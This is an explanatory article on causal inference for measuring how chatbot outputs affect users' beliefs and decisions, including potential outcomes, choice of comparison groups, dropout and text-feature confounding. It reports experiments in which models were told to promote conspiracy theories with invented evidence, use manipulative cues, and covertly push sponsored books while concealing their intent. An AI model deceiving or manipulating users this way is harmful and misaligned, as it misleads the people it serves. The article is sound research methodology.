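# Measuring Causal Effects of AI Model Outputs on Users' Beliefs and Decisions

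## What it means for a model's output to change a belief or decision

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another. Researchers use its methods to test whether text produced by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what readers believe or do. Claims that a chatbot persuades people, manipulates them, or gives them bad advice are causal claims, and they are harder to test than they look. Most of the tools for testing them come from medicine and the social sciences.

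Suppose Amina wants to borrow £8,000 to pay off her credit cards. She describes her situation to a chatbot, reads the answer, thinks about it and borrows £4,000 instead. Many people now use AI for help with their finances. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, surveyed consumers in April 2026 for *The Mills Review*, and 17% of those managing debt reported using AI for it. Only 26% of consumers agreed that tools like ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, and only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot's advice went wrong. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports wider use in the United States, where 48% of an online sample had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

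Amina planned to borrow £8,000 before she read the chatbot's answer and £4,000 afterwards. The drop suggests that the answer changed her decision, but people also decide to borrow less on their own. To measure the answer's effect, we would have to compare the £4,000 with the amount she would have borrowed had she never opened the chatbot, which nobody observed.

### Potential outcomes and the average effect

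The usual notation for this problem goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). The treatment, T, is what the researcher varies. Here T = 1 if a person uses the chatbot and T = 0 if not. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), the amounts they would borrow with and without the chatbot. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two amounts ever occurs, so researchers cannot observe the effect on any one person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

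The table below shows both potential outcomes for Amina and three other people, although a researcher could never observe both for the same person. The last two columns show what a researcher would observe after randomly assigning two of the four people to the chatbot.

| Person | Borrows without chatbot, Y(0) | Borrows with chatbot, Y(1) | Effect | Group in one random draw | Amount observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
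| Amina | £8,000 | £4,000 | −£4,000 | chatbot | £4,000 |
| Ben | £6,000 | £6,000 | £0 | no chatbot | £6,000 |
| Carla | £2,000 | £4,000 | +£2,000 | chatbot | £4,000 |
| Dan | £8,000 | £2,000 | −£6,000 | no chatbot | £8,000 |
| Mean | £6,000 | £4,000 | −£2,000 | | |

The mean of the effect column is the average treatment effect (ATE), written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the population. Here it is −£2,000. The researcher can only subtract the average of one observed group from that of the other, which in this draw gives £4,000 − £7,000 = −£3,000, an error of £1,000. The six ways to send two of these four people to the chatbot give differences of £0, −£1,000 (twice), −£3,000 (twice) and −£4,000. None of these equals the ATE, but their average is exactly −£2,000. Randomisation recovers the ATE in the sense that chance errors fall on both sides of the true value and average to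 zero. With hundreds of people instead of four, the errors become small.

Suppose instead that people choose whether to consult the chatbot, and that only Ben and Carla, who would borrow least anyway, do so. They borrow £5,000 on average and the other two borrow £8,000, so the chatbot seems to cut borrowing by £3,000. But it raised Ben and Carla's borrowing by £1,000 on average. A larger sample of people like these four would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

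That £1,000 effect among people who choose to use the chatbot is worth knowing, but it isn't the ATE. The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand, and studies with different estimands can get different results without either being wrong. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the lives of people who follow a model's financial advice every year, and nearly all of the simulated savers had more than $10,000 in savings at age 30. As they point out, this is the effect of following the advice. The effect of receiving it also depends on how many people would act on it, which their simulation does not estimate.

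The average effect can also be zero when the effects on individuals are large. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes twenty imaginary patients, ten of whom would die with a heart transplant and ten without one. The average effect is zero, but the transplant kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died. Similarly, a chatbot with no average effect on borrowing could harm some households' budgets and help others.

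We also can't tell from an experiment how many people's minds the treatment changed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the persuasion rate, P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), which is the share of people who act under treatment among those who would not have acted without it. Suppose 30 in 100 people take a loan without the chatbot and 40 in 100 take one with it. If the chatbot deterred nobody, it persuaded 10 of the 70 who would not otherwise have taken a loan, or 14%. But it could also have persuaded 40 of those 70 and deterred all 30 of the others, which makes the rate 57%. Both cases produce the same data, so a larger experiment would not distinguish them.

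### Three assumptions

The arithmetic above leaned on assumptions that are easy to state and, with chatbots, easy to break.

One assumption is that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment, and that the treatment comes in a single version. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. In symbols, Yᵢ(t₁, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ) for each person i, and the outcome observed under treatment t is Yᵢ(t). If Amina reads her chatbot's answer aloud to Dan, who is in the group without a chatbot, this interference means his outcome no longer shows what he would have done on his own.

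The part of this assumption that rules out hidden versions of the treatment is the harder one to meet, because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Choukhmane and colleagues put each person's request through GPT-5.2 five times and turned each reply into a recommended share of savings to hold in equities. For the typical person, the five recommendations had a standard deviation (roughly the usual distance from the mean) of 6.5 percentage points. Most of that variation came from the model wording its advice anew each time, and little from converting the words into numbers. Someone who uses the chatbot therefore gets one of many possible answers at random. If all the answers have the same effect, this doesn't matter. Otherwise the estimand has to be an average over the answers the system tends to produce, and it is specific to that model, with those settings, at that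 time.

Ignorability is the assumption that treatment is statistically independent of each potential outcome, written Y(t) ⊥ T for t = 0 and 1. It no longer held when Ben and Carla chose for themselves. A weaker form, Y(t) ⊥ T | X, requires independence only among people with the same background characteristics X, such as income and existing debt. Without randomisation, a researcher has to argue that X contains everything relevant, and cannot determine from the data whether it does.

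Overlap, also called positivity, requires that people of every kind under study have some chance of ending up in either group: 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1. If a bank offers its chatbot only to customers with good credit, adjustment cannot show how the chatbot affects customers with bad credit. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that when the treatment is a feature of a text, X includes the rest of the text (its length, content and style). This makes overlap much harder to achieve.

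*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) explains that proper randomisation guarantees ignorability and overlap. Randomisation does not rule out interference between users or hidden versions of the treatment. It also supports causal claims only about what the researcher randomised, which is why the definition of the treatment matters.

### Four levels at which to define the treatment

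"The effect of the chatbot's output" could mean at least four things.

| What varies | Question that the effect answers |
|---|---|
| Access to a system | Do people borrow less if they can consult the chatbot? |
| The model or its instructions | Would they borrow less if the company changed the model or told it to behave differently? |
| One exact text | Does this answer lead to less borrowing than that one? |
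| A feature of texts | Do confident answers lead to more borrowing than tentative ones with the same content? |

Somebody deciding whether to offer or allow a system at all needs to know the effect of access to it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited 600 people, 150 of them to act as advisers, and kept 572 after exclusions. Those who were not advisers had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the split was binding. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. However, the advised participants first stated a provisional choice while the others went straight to a final one, so the groups differed in more than whether they received advice. The effect being measured also depends on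 what the comparison group receives. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group one-sided information cards to read, so they estimated what a conversation adds to reading rather than the effect of a conversation compared with nothing.

An access experiment doesn't show why a system has its effect, and changing the system's instructions can greatly change the result. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people discuss a financial misconception they held with a chatbot. When the chatbot was instructed to correct the misconception, belief in it fell by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, relative to people who did an unrelated task. When it was instructed only to discuss the misconception, belief rose by about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The gap is so wide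 that its direction is hard to doubt, but the exact figure is less certain because the researchers applied one exclusion filter only to the correcting group. Dropping people from one group after randomisation can make the groups less comparable.

The level of the exact text is close to useless for most purposes, though it seems the most precise of the four and may be all a bank needs to choose between two draft warnings. Text is high-dimensional, which means that it can vary in a vast number of ways at once. If an answer about a loan has thirty places where the writer could choose between two wordings, it has more than a billion possible versions. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) discusses a lecturer who hopes that a better course description will attract more students. Almost every description in the university's records occurs only once, so she can't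 average enrolment across courses with the same text. Even if she learned which paragraph worked best, she could hardly use it for every course. The chatbot's answer to Amina has the same problem. It refers to her cards and her income, so knowing its effect on her is little help in predicting how the chatbot's next paragraph will affect somebody else.

Researchers usually want the effect of a feature that many texts share, such as confidence or the use of numbers. They need a rule for deciding which texts have the feature, and Egami and colleagues call this rule a codebook function. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) is an experiment on such features. Its 285 American participants read advice written in the style of an AI system, a professional or an online community, with the same facts, figures and recommendation in every version. Tone and the format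 of the reasoning changed together, so the experiment measured their combined effect. The outcomes were ratings, including participants' intention to rely on the advice, and no actual decision was at stake.

It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a feature with the rest of the text held fixed from the effect of assigning a label to a text. If a company tells its model to sound confident, the answers may also get shorter and lose their caveats. The instruction's overall effect is real and may be all the company cares about, but part of it could come from the missing caveats. If nobody has coded the answers for caveats, their absence is an unmeasured treatment.

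### Persuasion, manipulation and bad advice as outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A difference in average belief between two groups is evidence of persuasion but cannot by itself show manipulation, because a sound argument and a trick may change beliefs by the same amount. The researchers therefore count manipulative cues in the model's text as a proxy for process harm, and separately measure changes in what participants believe and do as a proxy for outcome harm.

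To show that advice harmed someone, a study needs a standard of what is good for that person as well as an estimate of the advice's effect. In the table, Carla borrows £2,000 more because of the chatbot. Whether this harms her depends on the interest rate and on what the money is for, neither of which can be inferred from the amount borrowed. The study therefore has to choose an outcome where it is clear whether higher or lower is worse, such as interest paid over a year, and compare it with what the person would have paid without the advice. An answer that contains mistakes does no harm in this sense if readers ignore it or would have made the same mistakes without it.

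### Units for the size of an effect

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report differences in percentage points. Ross and colleagues counted the people whose belief in their misconception strengthened by at least 5 points. This happened to 10.8% of people after an unrelated task and 27.6% after a chat with a bot that wasn't instructed to correct them, although the chat group's average belief hardly changed. The difference is 16.8 percentage points, and the rate was more than two and a half times as high after the chat. They print the difference as 16.8%, which a reader could mistake for a rise from 10.8% to 12.6%.

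Scores on a scale are harder to compare, because 5 points on one questionnaire may mean more than 20 on another. Researchers commonly address this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. The amounts that the four borrowers in the table would borrow without the chatbot have a standard deviation of about £2,450, so an effect of −£2,000 is about −0.8 standard deviations. The result has no units, so it can be compared across studies, but it depends on who took part. The same −£2,000 effect would be about −1.6 standard deviations among people whose borrowing varied half as much.

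## Experiments that randomise the AI system people use

The most common way to measure how a chatbot affects people is to randomly assign which chatbot they talk to, or whether they talk to one at all. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a fairly standard version of this procedure in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

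Participants began by describing a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and giving a baseline rating of their belief in it, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A computer then assigned each of them, with equal probability, to a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory or one instructed to argue against it. They chatted for a few minutes and rated their belief again on the same scale, and the researchers compared the two groups. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it.

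Random assignment makes the groups comparable even without a baseline measure, but a baseline makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences in their initial answers. If the two ratings have correlation r, adjusting for the first multiplies the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) by about √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.6, which improves precision as much as nearly tripling the number of participants would. However, people who answer the same question twice, with an argument in between, can easily guess what the experiment is about.

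The comparison should also keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever the chatbot then did, a rule known as intention to treat. This mattered in Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, which also randomised which of four companies' models people talked to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it, and belief in that group fell by 14.0 points. Excluding the conversations where GPT-5.2 didn't follow the instruction would leave only the theories and people for which it did, and these may differ from the rest.

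### What the comparison group receives

Everyone in these experiments heard an argument about their theory, so random assignment supports only the comparison between the two chatbots, a gap of 25.7 points in the first experiment. Treating the 13.6-point rise and the 12.1-point fall as the chatbots' separate effects assumes that average belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If a few minutes' thought about a theory would have raised belief by 3 points anyway, the effects would be +10.6 and −15.1, and arguing against the theories would look clearly stronger than arguing for them. Costello and colleagues' conclusion that the two effects were about equal, and so that truth had no consistent advantage, therefore depends on there being no such drift.

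They left out a control group because people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic in earlier experiments had hardly changed their beliefs. Three members of the team published one of those earlier studies in *Science* in 2024. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes for the journal that the study's published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described them, and that a mistake in merging code had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The September 2026 correction to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gives samples of 748 and 1,346 people and still puts the fall in belief at about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags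 paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

So the errors don't seem to undermine the assumption. A larger doubt is that the 2024 participants already believed their theories, whereas the later participants were undecided, so their beliefs may have been more likely to drift.

What the comparison group does while the others talk to the chatbot determines which question an experiment answers.

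| Comparison group | What the difference between groups estimates |
|---|---|
| No contact | Everything about the session, including the time spent thinking about the topic |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | What discussing this topic does, beyond the experience of chatting |
| Static information on the same topic | What conversation adds to reading |
| Search page | What changes if people switch from searching to chatting |
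| Same chatbot without the instruction to persuade | What the instruction changes |
| Human adviser | How the AI compares with a person |

An experiment can include more than one comparison condition. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Talking to a chatbot that challenged their specific claims reduced their confidence in those claims compared with both a control conversation and a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the chatbot's arguments had an effect beyond that of contradiction alone.

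The choice of comparison group can even change which topics look dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants supported or opposed a policy, divided a hypothetical sum such as $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictional food supplements. Some then had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The comparison group instead turned over cards that also favoured one side.

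One outcome was whether people who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. The table shows how often this happened when the chatbot was explicitly told to manipulate people. The percentages were calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject | Chatbot told to manipulate | Cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.1% | 16.8% | 4.76 |
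| Public policy | 56.2% | 46.8% | 1.46 |
| Health | 58.7% | 57.7% | 1.04 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio divides the chatbot group's odds by the card group's. In finance the odds ratio was 4.76, but the share of people who moved was only about 2.9 times as large. The chatbot moved a larger share of people in health than in finance, even though the odds ratios make it look very effective in finance and ineffective in health. This is because the health cards worked far better than the finance cards, perhaps because they carried what looked like reviews from ordinary users. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that strong cards may partly explain the weak results in health. The three subjects might well have ranked differently if the comparison group had received nothing.

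An experiment with several comparison groups can also split one effect into parts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

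In one group, participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Another group talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% chose one. When the same chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61.2% did. Moving from search to chat therefore added 4.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the instruction to persuade added 34.4. Without the neutral chatbot, the researchers would have found a difference of 38.8 points and could not have said how much of it came from the conversational format. The pattern held for the models they tested from all five companies.

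### Labels, concealment and instructions to be accurate

Salvi and colleagues then tested two variations on the persuasive chatbot. In the first, participants saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books had a "Sponsored" label. 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book. In the second, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, and 40.7% chose a sponsored book.

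The evidence that labels have no effect is weak. The researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, on separately recruited people, so they did not randomise who saw a label. The difference of 5.7 points also has a standard error of about 3.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1. The experiment does show that most of the persuasive effect remained when the chatbot was labelled, since 55.5% is still far above 20%.

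The labelled and concealed versions ran at the same time with random assignment between them, so the 14.8-point gap between them is more reliable. Concealment seems to have reduced the chatbot's influence because it had to write less one-sidedly. Its descriptions of sponsored books were longer than those of other books by 29 words in the concealed version and by 64 words in the labelled version.

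Concealment also made the promotion harder to spot. The researchers asked participants which books the system had favoured and scored each person by the share of their answers that were right, with a zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 35.1% with labels, 17.9% with undisclosed persuasion and 9.5% with concealment. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore accept a smaller effect so that fewer people noticed, and still sell far more sponsored books than with a neutral chatbot.

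Costello and colleagues' test of an instruction to be accurate has a similar weakness. In their second experiment, the standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to invent evidence, raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when arguing for them. In the third, they withdrew that permission and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The experiments used different samples, with average ages of 59 and 48, so the rise may have been smaller because participants in the third were harder to persuade. The team also did not preregister a separate plan for the third experiment.

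That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the data well, though. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 12.9 points in the second experiment and 11.0 in the third, so the new participants were about as open to persuasion in that direction. Age also didn't reliably predict how far people's beliefs moved. The instruction did change what the model wrote. When the model was promoting a theory, an automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its supporting claims false, down from 22.8% without the instruction.

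Part of the drop came from conversations where the model didn't promote the theory as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations with that instruction, often because the accurate information the model presented led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so the overall average rise of 4.6 points implies a rise of nearly 8 points in the others. A chatbot can still mislead people with true statements if it selects the suggestive ones and leaves out the context.

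The fourth experiment compared different companies' models more cleanly because it assigned them at random. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, while GPT-5.2 lowered it. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the others is large enough to show that the choice of model matters. However, the Gemini treatment had hidden versions, because Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment. The 16.1-point figure is therefore an average over two models.

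### Manipulative language and its results

Akbulut and colleagues say that an attempt at manipulation does process harm whether or not it succeeds, but does outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. If manipulative language reliably predicted such changes in belief or behaviour, developers could estimate outcome harm by reading transcripts, without experimenting on people.

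The researchers had a language model check every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When the chatbot was explicitly told to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. The figure was 8.8% for another group, whose chatbot had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was given no instructions to manipulate.

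This large difference in language had almost no effect on opinions. The chatbot strengthened the existing leaning of 56.2% of eligible people when it had instructions to manipulate and 55.1% when it didn't, compared with 46.8% for the cards. In finance and health, explicit instructions strengthened leanings more than the hidden goal alone. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the cues were responsible.

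They also found that people changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on institutions or other sources. These associations don't show that the cues had an effect, because nobody randomised the cues. A chatbot might appeal to fear when a person is already resisting, which would make fear look counterproductive even if it helped to persuade.

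The cues were also hard to count accurately. The model that counted them classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but on a set of difficult cases it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases agreed with the model only slightly more than expected by chance. Errors like these tend to make a real relationship harder to detect. This evidence suggests that counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring what people do, though a more accurate count might predict it better.

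Based on the same experiments, the team warned that results from one country may not apply in another. In 22 of 24 tests, outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US. But these tests pooled people from different conditions, so they compare how often people in each country changed their minds or took an action, not how much the chatbot contributed. If Indian participants are more willing to sign a petition whatever they have just read, the tests will show a difference even if the chatbot has the same effect everywhere. To show that the effect varies, the researchers would have to compare the difference in outcomes between chatbot and cards across countries.

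### Accurate models and the people who use them

In the experiments so far, researchers instructed the chatbot to push people toward a particular belief or decision. Many people worry more about ordinary advice, where the chatbot is meant to help and the question is whether users make better decisions as a result.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as looking after themselves at home or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them either to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

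| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure, so they didn't benefit from the models' knowledge. A model tested alone gets the whole scenario, but a person using one has to decide which symptoms to mention, pick out the right suggestion from the reply, and act on it. Advice can go wrong at any of these steps, and testing the model alone doesn't cover them.

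These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a worried person forgets to mention. However much the results improve, though, a test score will still measure how often the model is right, while the experiment measures how much better people do with the model than with the sources they would otherwise use. A bank therefore can't infer from a chatbot's score on a finance exam that Amina will choose a cheaper loan after talking to it. The sources people would otherwise use include search engines, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would help somebody who had nothing else.

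### Dropout and guessing the aim

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. Suppose each group has 50 people who rate a claim at 40 and 50 who rate it at 60, so both groups average 50. One chatbot argues for the claim and persuades nobody, but 20 of the people who rated it at 40 find the chatbot tiresome and quit. The average among those who remain is 52.5, so the chatbot seems to have raised belief by 2.5 points.

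Equal dropout in the two groups does not rule this out. If the chatbot arguing against the claim instead drives away 20 believers, each group loses 20 people and the averages are 52.5 and 47.5. The chatbots appear to have created a 5-point gap, although again nobody has changed their mind.

The baseline measure offers some protection here, because everyone who stayed in this example gives the same answer before and after, so an analysis of changes would correctly find no effect. Costello and colleagues analysed changes, and they report that dropout did not differ between the groups given arguments for and against. Dropout could still bias their results if it depended on how people would have responded to the argument, for example if those who found it unconvincing were more likely to give up halfway through.

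Uneven group sizes can be a sign of a problem with allocation or dropout. Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of participants to each condition, but their finance experiments had 1,144 and 1,145 people in the two chatbot groups and 1,020 in the card group. If everyone had the same chance of each condition, an imbalance that large would occur about once in a hundred times. It may have been chance, the allocation may not have been exactly even, or more people may have dropped out of the card group. Any resulting bias would have to be large to explain away the gap between 49.1% and 16.8%.

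Another threat is that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates a conspiracy theory, reads a chatbot's case for it and then rates it again on the same scale can easily guess what the experiment is about.

Costello and colleagues reply by citing earlier research in which demand effects made little difference to online experiments. They also point to their fourth experiment, in which participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Chatbots that promoted a theory raised belief in it a good deal but barely changed what people said they would share, and the researchers argue that a wish to please would have affected both. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone might change a belief rating to please a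 researcher but still be unwilling to put their name to a post.

The shopping experiment's results are harder to explain in this way. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the undisclosed persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and people can't try to please a researcher by choosing sponsored books if they don't know that any are sponsored. Participants also expected to receive the book they picked, which gave them a reason to choose one they wanted.

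Measuring decisions is also useful because people's opinions of a chatbot can change without any visible change in their behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each discussed a charity with one of eight chatbots that differed in how optimistic, authoritative and emotional they sounded. The chatbot's overall personality affected how people saw it but had no detectable effect on their decisions about donating. People tended to give more after talking to a pessimistic chatbot, although they found it less trustworthy and less competent. With about 45 people per chatbot, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on donations. Still, a company could misjudge its chatbot's influence if it relied on asking users whether they trusted it.

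### Bundles, beliefs and harm

Random assignment of a system or an instruction identifies the effect of everything that changes with it. The 34.4-point effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiment therefore reflects everything their chatbot did differently when told to persuade. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often than to the sponsored ones.

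Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot had been least enthusiastic about the alternatives. But the experiment did not randomise how enthusiastic the chatbot was, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been less enthusiastic about the alternatives with readers who were easier to steer. A regulator deciding whether to allow instructions to persuade needs only their overall effect, but deciding whether to ban disparaging remarks about unsponsored products would require an experiment that varied those remarks.

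A large effect on choices also doesn't show that anybody ended up worse off. Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued the book they had chosen by offering them $1 in place of it. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, but it may equally show that the books were close substitutes. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of which was randomly chosen to be sponsored, so a reader who followed its advice still got something close to what they had asked for. Most people in every group also preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that they didn't care much which book they got.

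After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently minded the sponsorship, although by then they also knew what the experiment was about. A real advertiser could do more harm by paying to promote a book that nobody would otherwise want.

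The conspiracy experiments come closer to measuring harm, because a fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a rise in error. Outside an experiment, users usually get no prompt correction, but how long the error would have lasted without one is unknown because the researchers were obliged to correct it. They told participants that the chatbot had probably misled them and had another chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but everyone who had heard the case for a theory received the correction, so there was no uncorrected group to compare them with. People who have just learned that they were deceived also have an obvious reason to lower their rating.

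Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real harm, so they measured proxies for it. In the finance part of the study, they gave people a small bonus to keep or to stake on the investment plan they had chosen. About 62% staked it after talking to the chatbot with instructions to manipulate, compared with 52% after reading the cards. This shows a greater willingness to back a plan, whichever plan it was. The main measures have the same limitation, because they count moves towards the safe fund and the risky fund alike, as long as it was the fund the chatbot was promoting. Both moves can't be bad for the same saver, and someone with thirty years until retirement might be better off moving towards the risky fund.

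## Why randomly assigned texts do not isolate the effect of one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether confident financial advice makes people borrow more than tentative advice does. She collects 200 chatbot answers about loans, marks each one as confident or tentative, and gives every participant one answer at random. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers comparable, but the confident answers may also be shorter or leave out warnings about interest. Recruiting more readers won't remove the effects of these other differences.

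In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) identify the conditions under which randomly assigning texts recovers the effect of one feature. Their examples are political advertisements and speeches, but the argument does not depend on the subject or on who wrote the text.

### Coded features and everything else

Let Xᵢ be the text that person i reads. The codebook function g turns it into a code, Zᵢ = g(Xᵢ), which is 1 if the text has the feature of interest and 0 if it doesn't. In an example from Egami and colleagues, the texts are candidates' biographies and the feature is that the candidate is a lawyer. A person can code each biography by reading it, or a program can search it for words such as "attorney". The code depends only on the text, so a reader who doesn't notice that the candidate is a lawyer has still received the treatment.

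Readers also react to features that nobody has coded. Fong and Grimmer describe these with another function, h, which the researcher doesn't know, and write Bᵢ = h(Xᵢ) for the unmeasured treatments in the text. They assume that Z and B together account for everything in the text that affects the average response, which lets them write a person's response as Yᵢ(Zᵢ, Bᵢ). The average effect of the feature is then

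ATE = Σ_b (E[Y(Z = 1, B = b)] − E[Y(Z = 0, B = b)]) × Pr(B = b).

To calculate this effect, we would group texts that are alike in every unmeasured respect that matters and, within each group, compare the average responses to texts with and without the feature. We would then average these differences, weighting each group by its share of the texts people read. Each group must include texts both with and without the feature, which is the overlap condition again.

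The researcher can't do this because she doesn't know B, but she can calculate the difference in means, E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]. Fong and Grimmer prove that, with randomly assigned texts and no interference between readers, this difference recovers the ATE if Z and B are independent, meaning that the unmeasured features are equally common in texts with and without the coded one, or if B has no effect on the average response. Even with randomly assigned texts, then, the researcher relies on the same sort of assumption as researchers who have no experiment and suppose that no omitted variable distorts their results.

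### A worked example

Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with an invented numerical example about whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout. The unmeasured treatment is whether the advertisement focuses on policy.

| | Not about policy | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout after a negative advertisement | 35% | 39% |
| Turnout after any other advertisement | 40% | 50% |
| Effect of negativity | −5 points | −11 points |

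Whether the difference in means is correct depends on the collection of advertisements people see. Here are two collections, with the share of each kind of advertisement.

| | Balanced collection | Unbalanced collection |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, not about policy | 24% | 30% |
| Negative, about policy | 36% | 10% |
| Other, not about policy | 16% | 20% |
| Other, about policy | 24% | 40% |
| True ATE | −0.086 | −0.080 |
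| Difference in means | −0.086 | −0.107 |

In the balanced collection, 60% of the negative advertisements and 60% of the others are about policy. The ATE is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × (−0.11) = −0.086, a fall of 8.6 percentage points. Average turnout is 37.4% after a negative advertisement and 46.0% after any other, so the difference in means is also −0.086.

In the unbalanced collection, only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two-thirds of the others. Half of all the advertisements are about policy, so the ATE is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.11) = −0.08. But average turnout is 36.0% after a negative advertisement and 46.7% after any other, a difference of −0.107. This difference overstates the effect of negativity by 2.7 points because it also includes the effect of policy content, which raises turnout and is less common in the negative advertisements. If a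 focus on policy had no effect on turnout, the error would disappear even though the collection is unbalanced.

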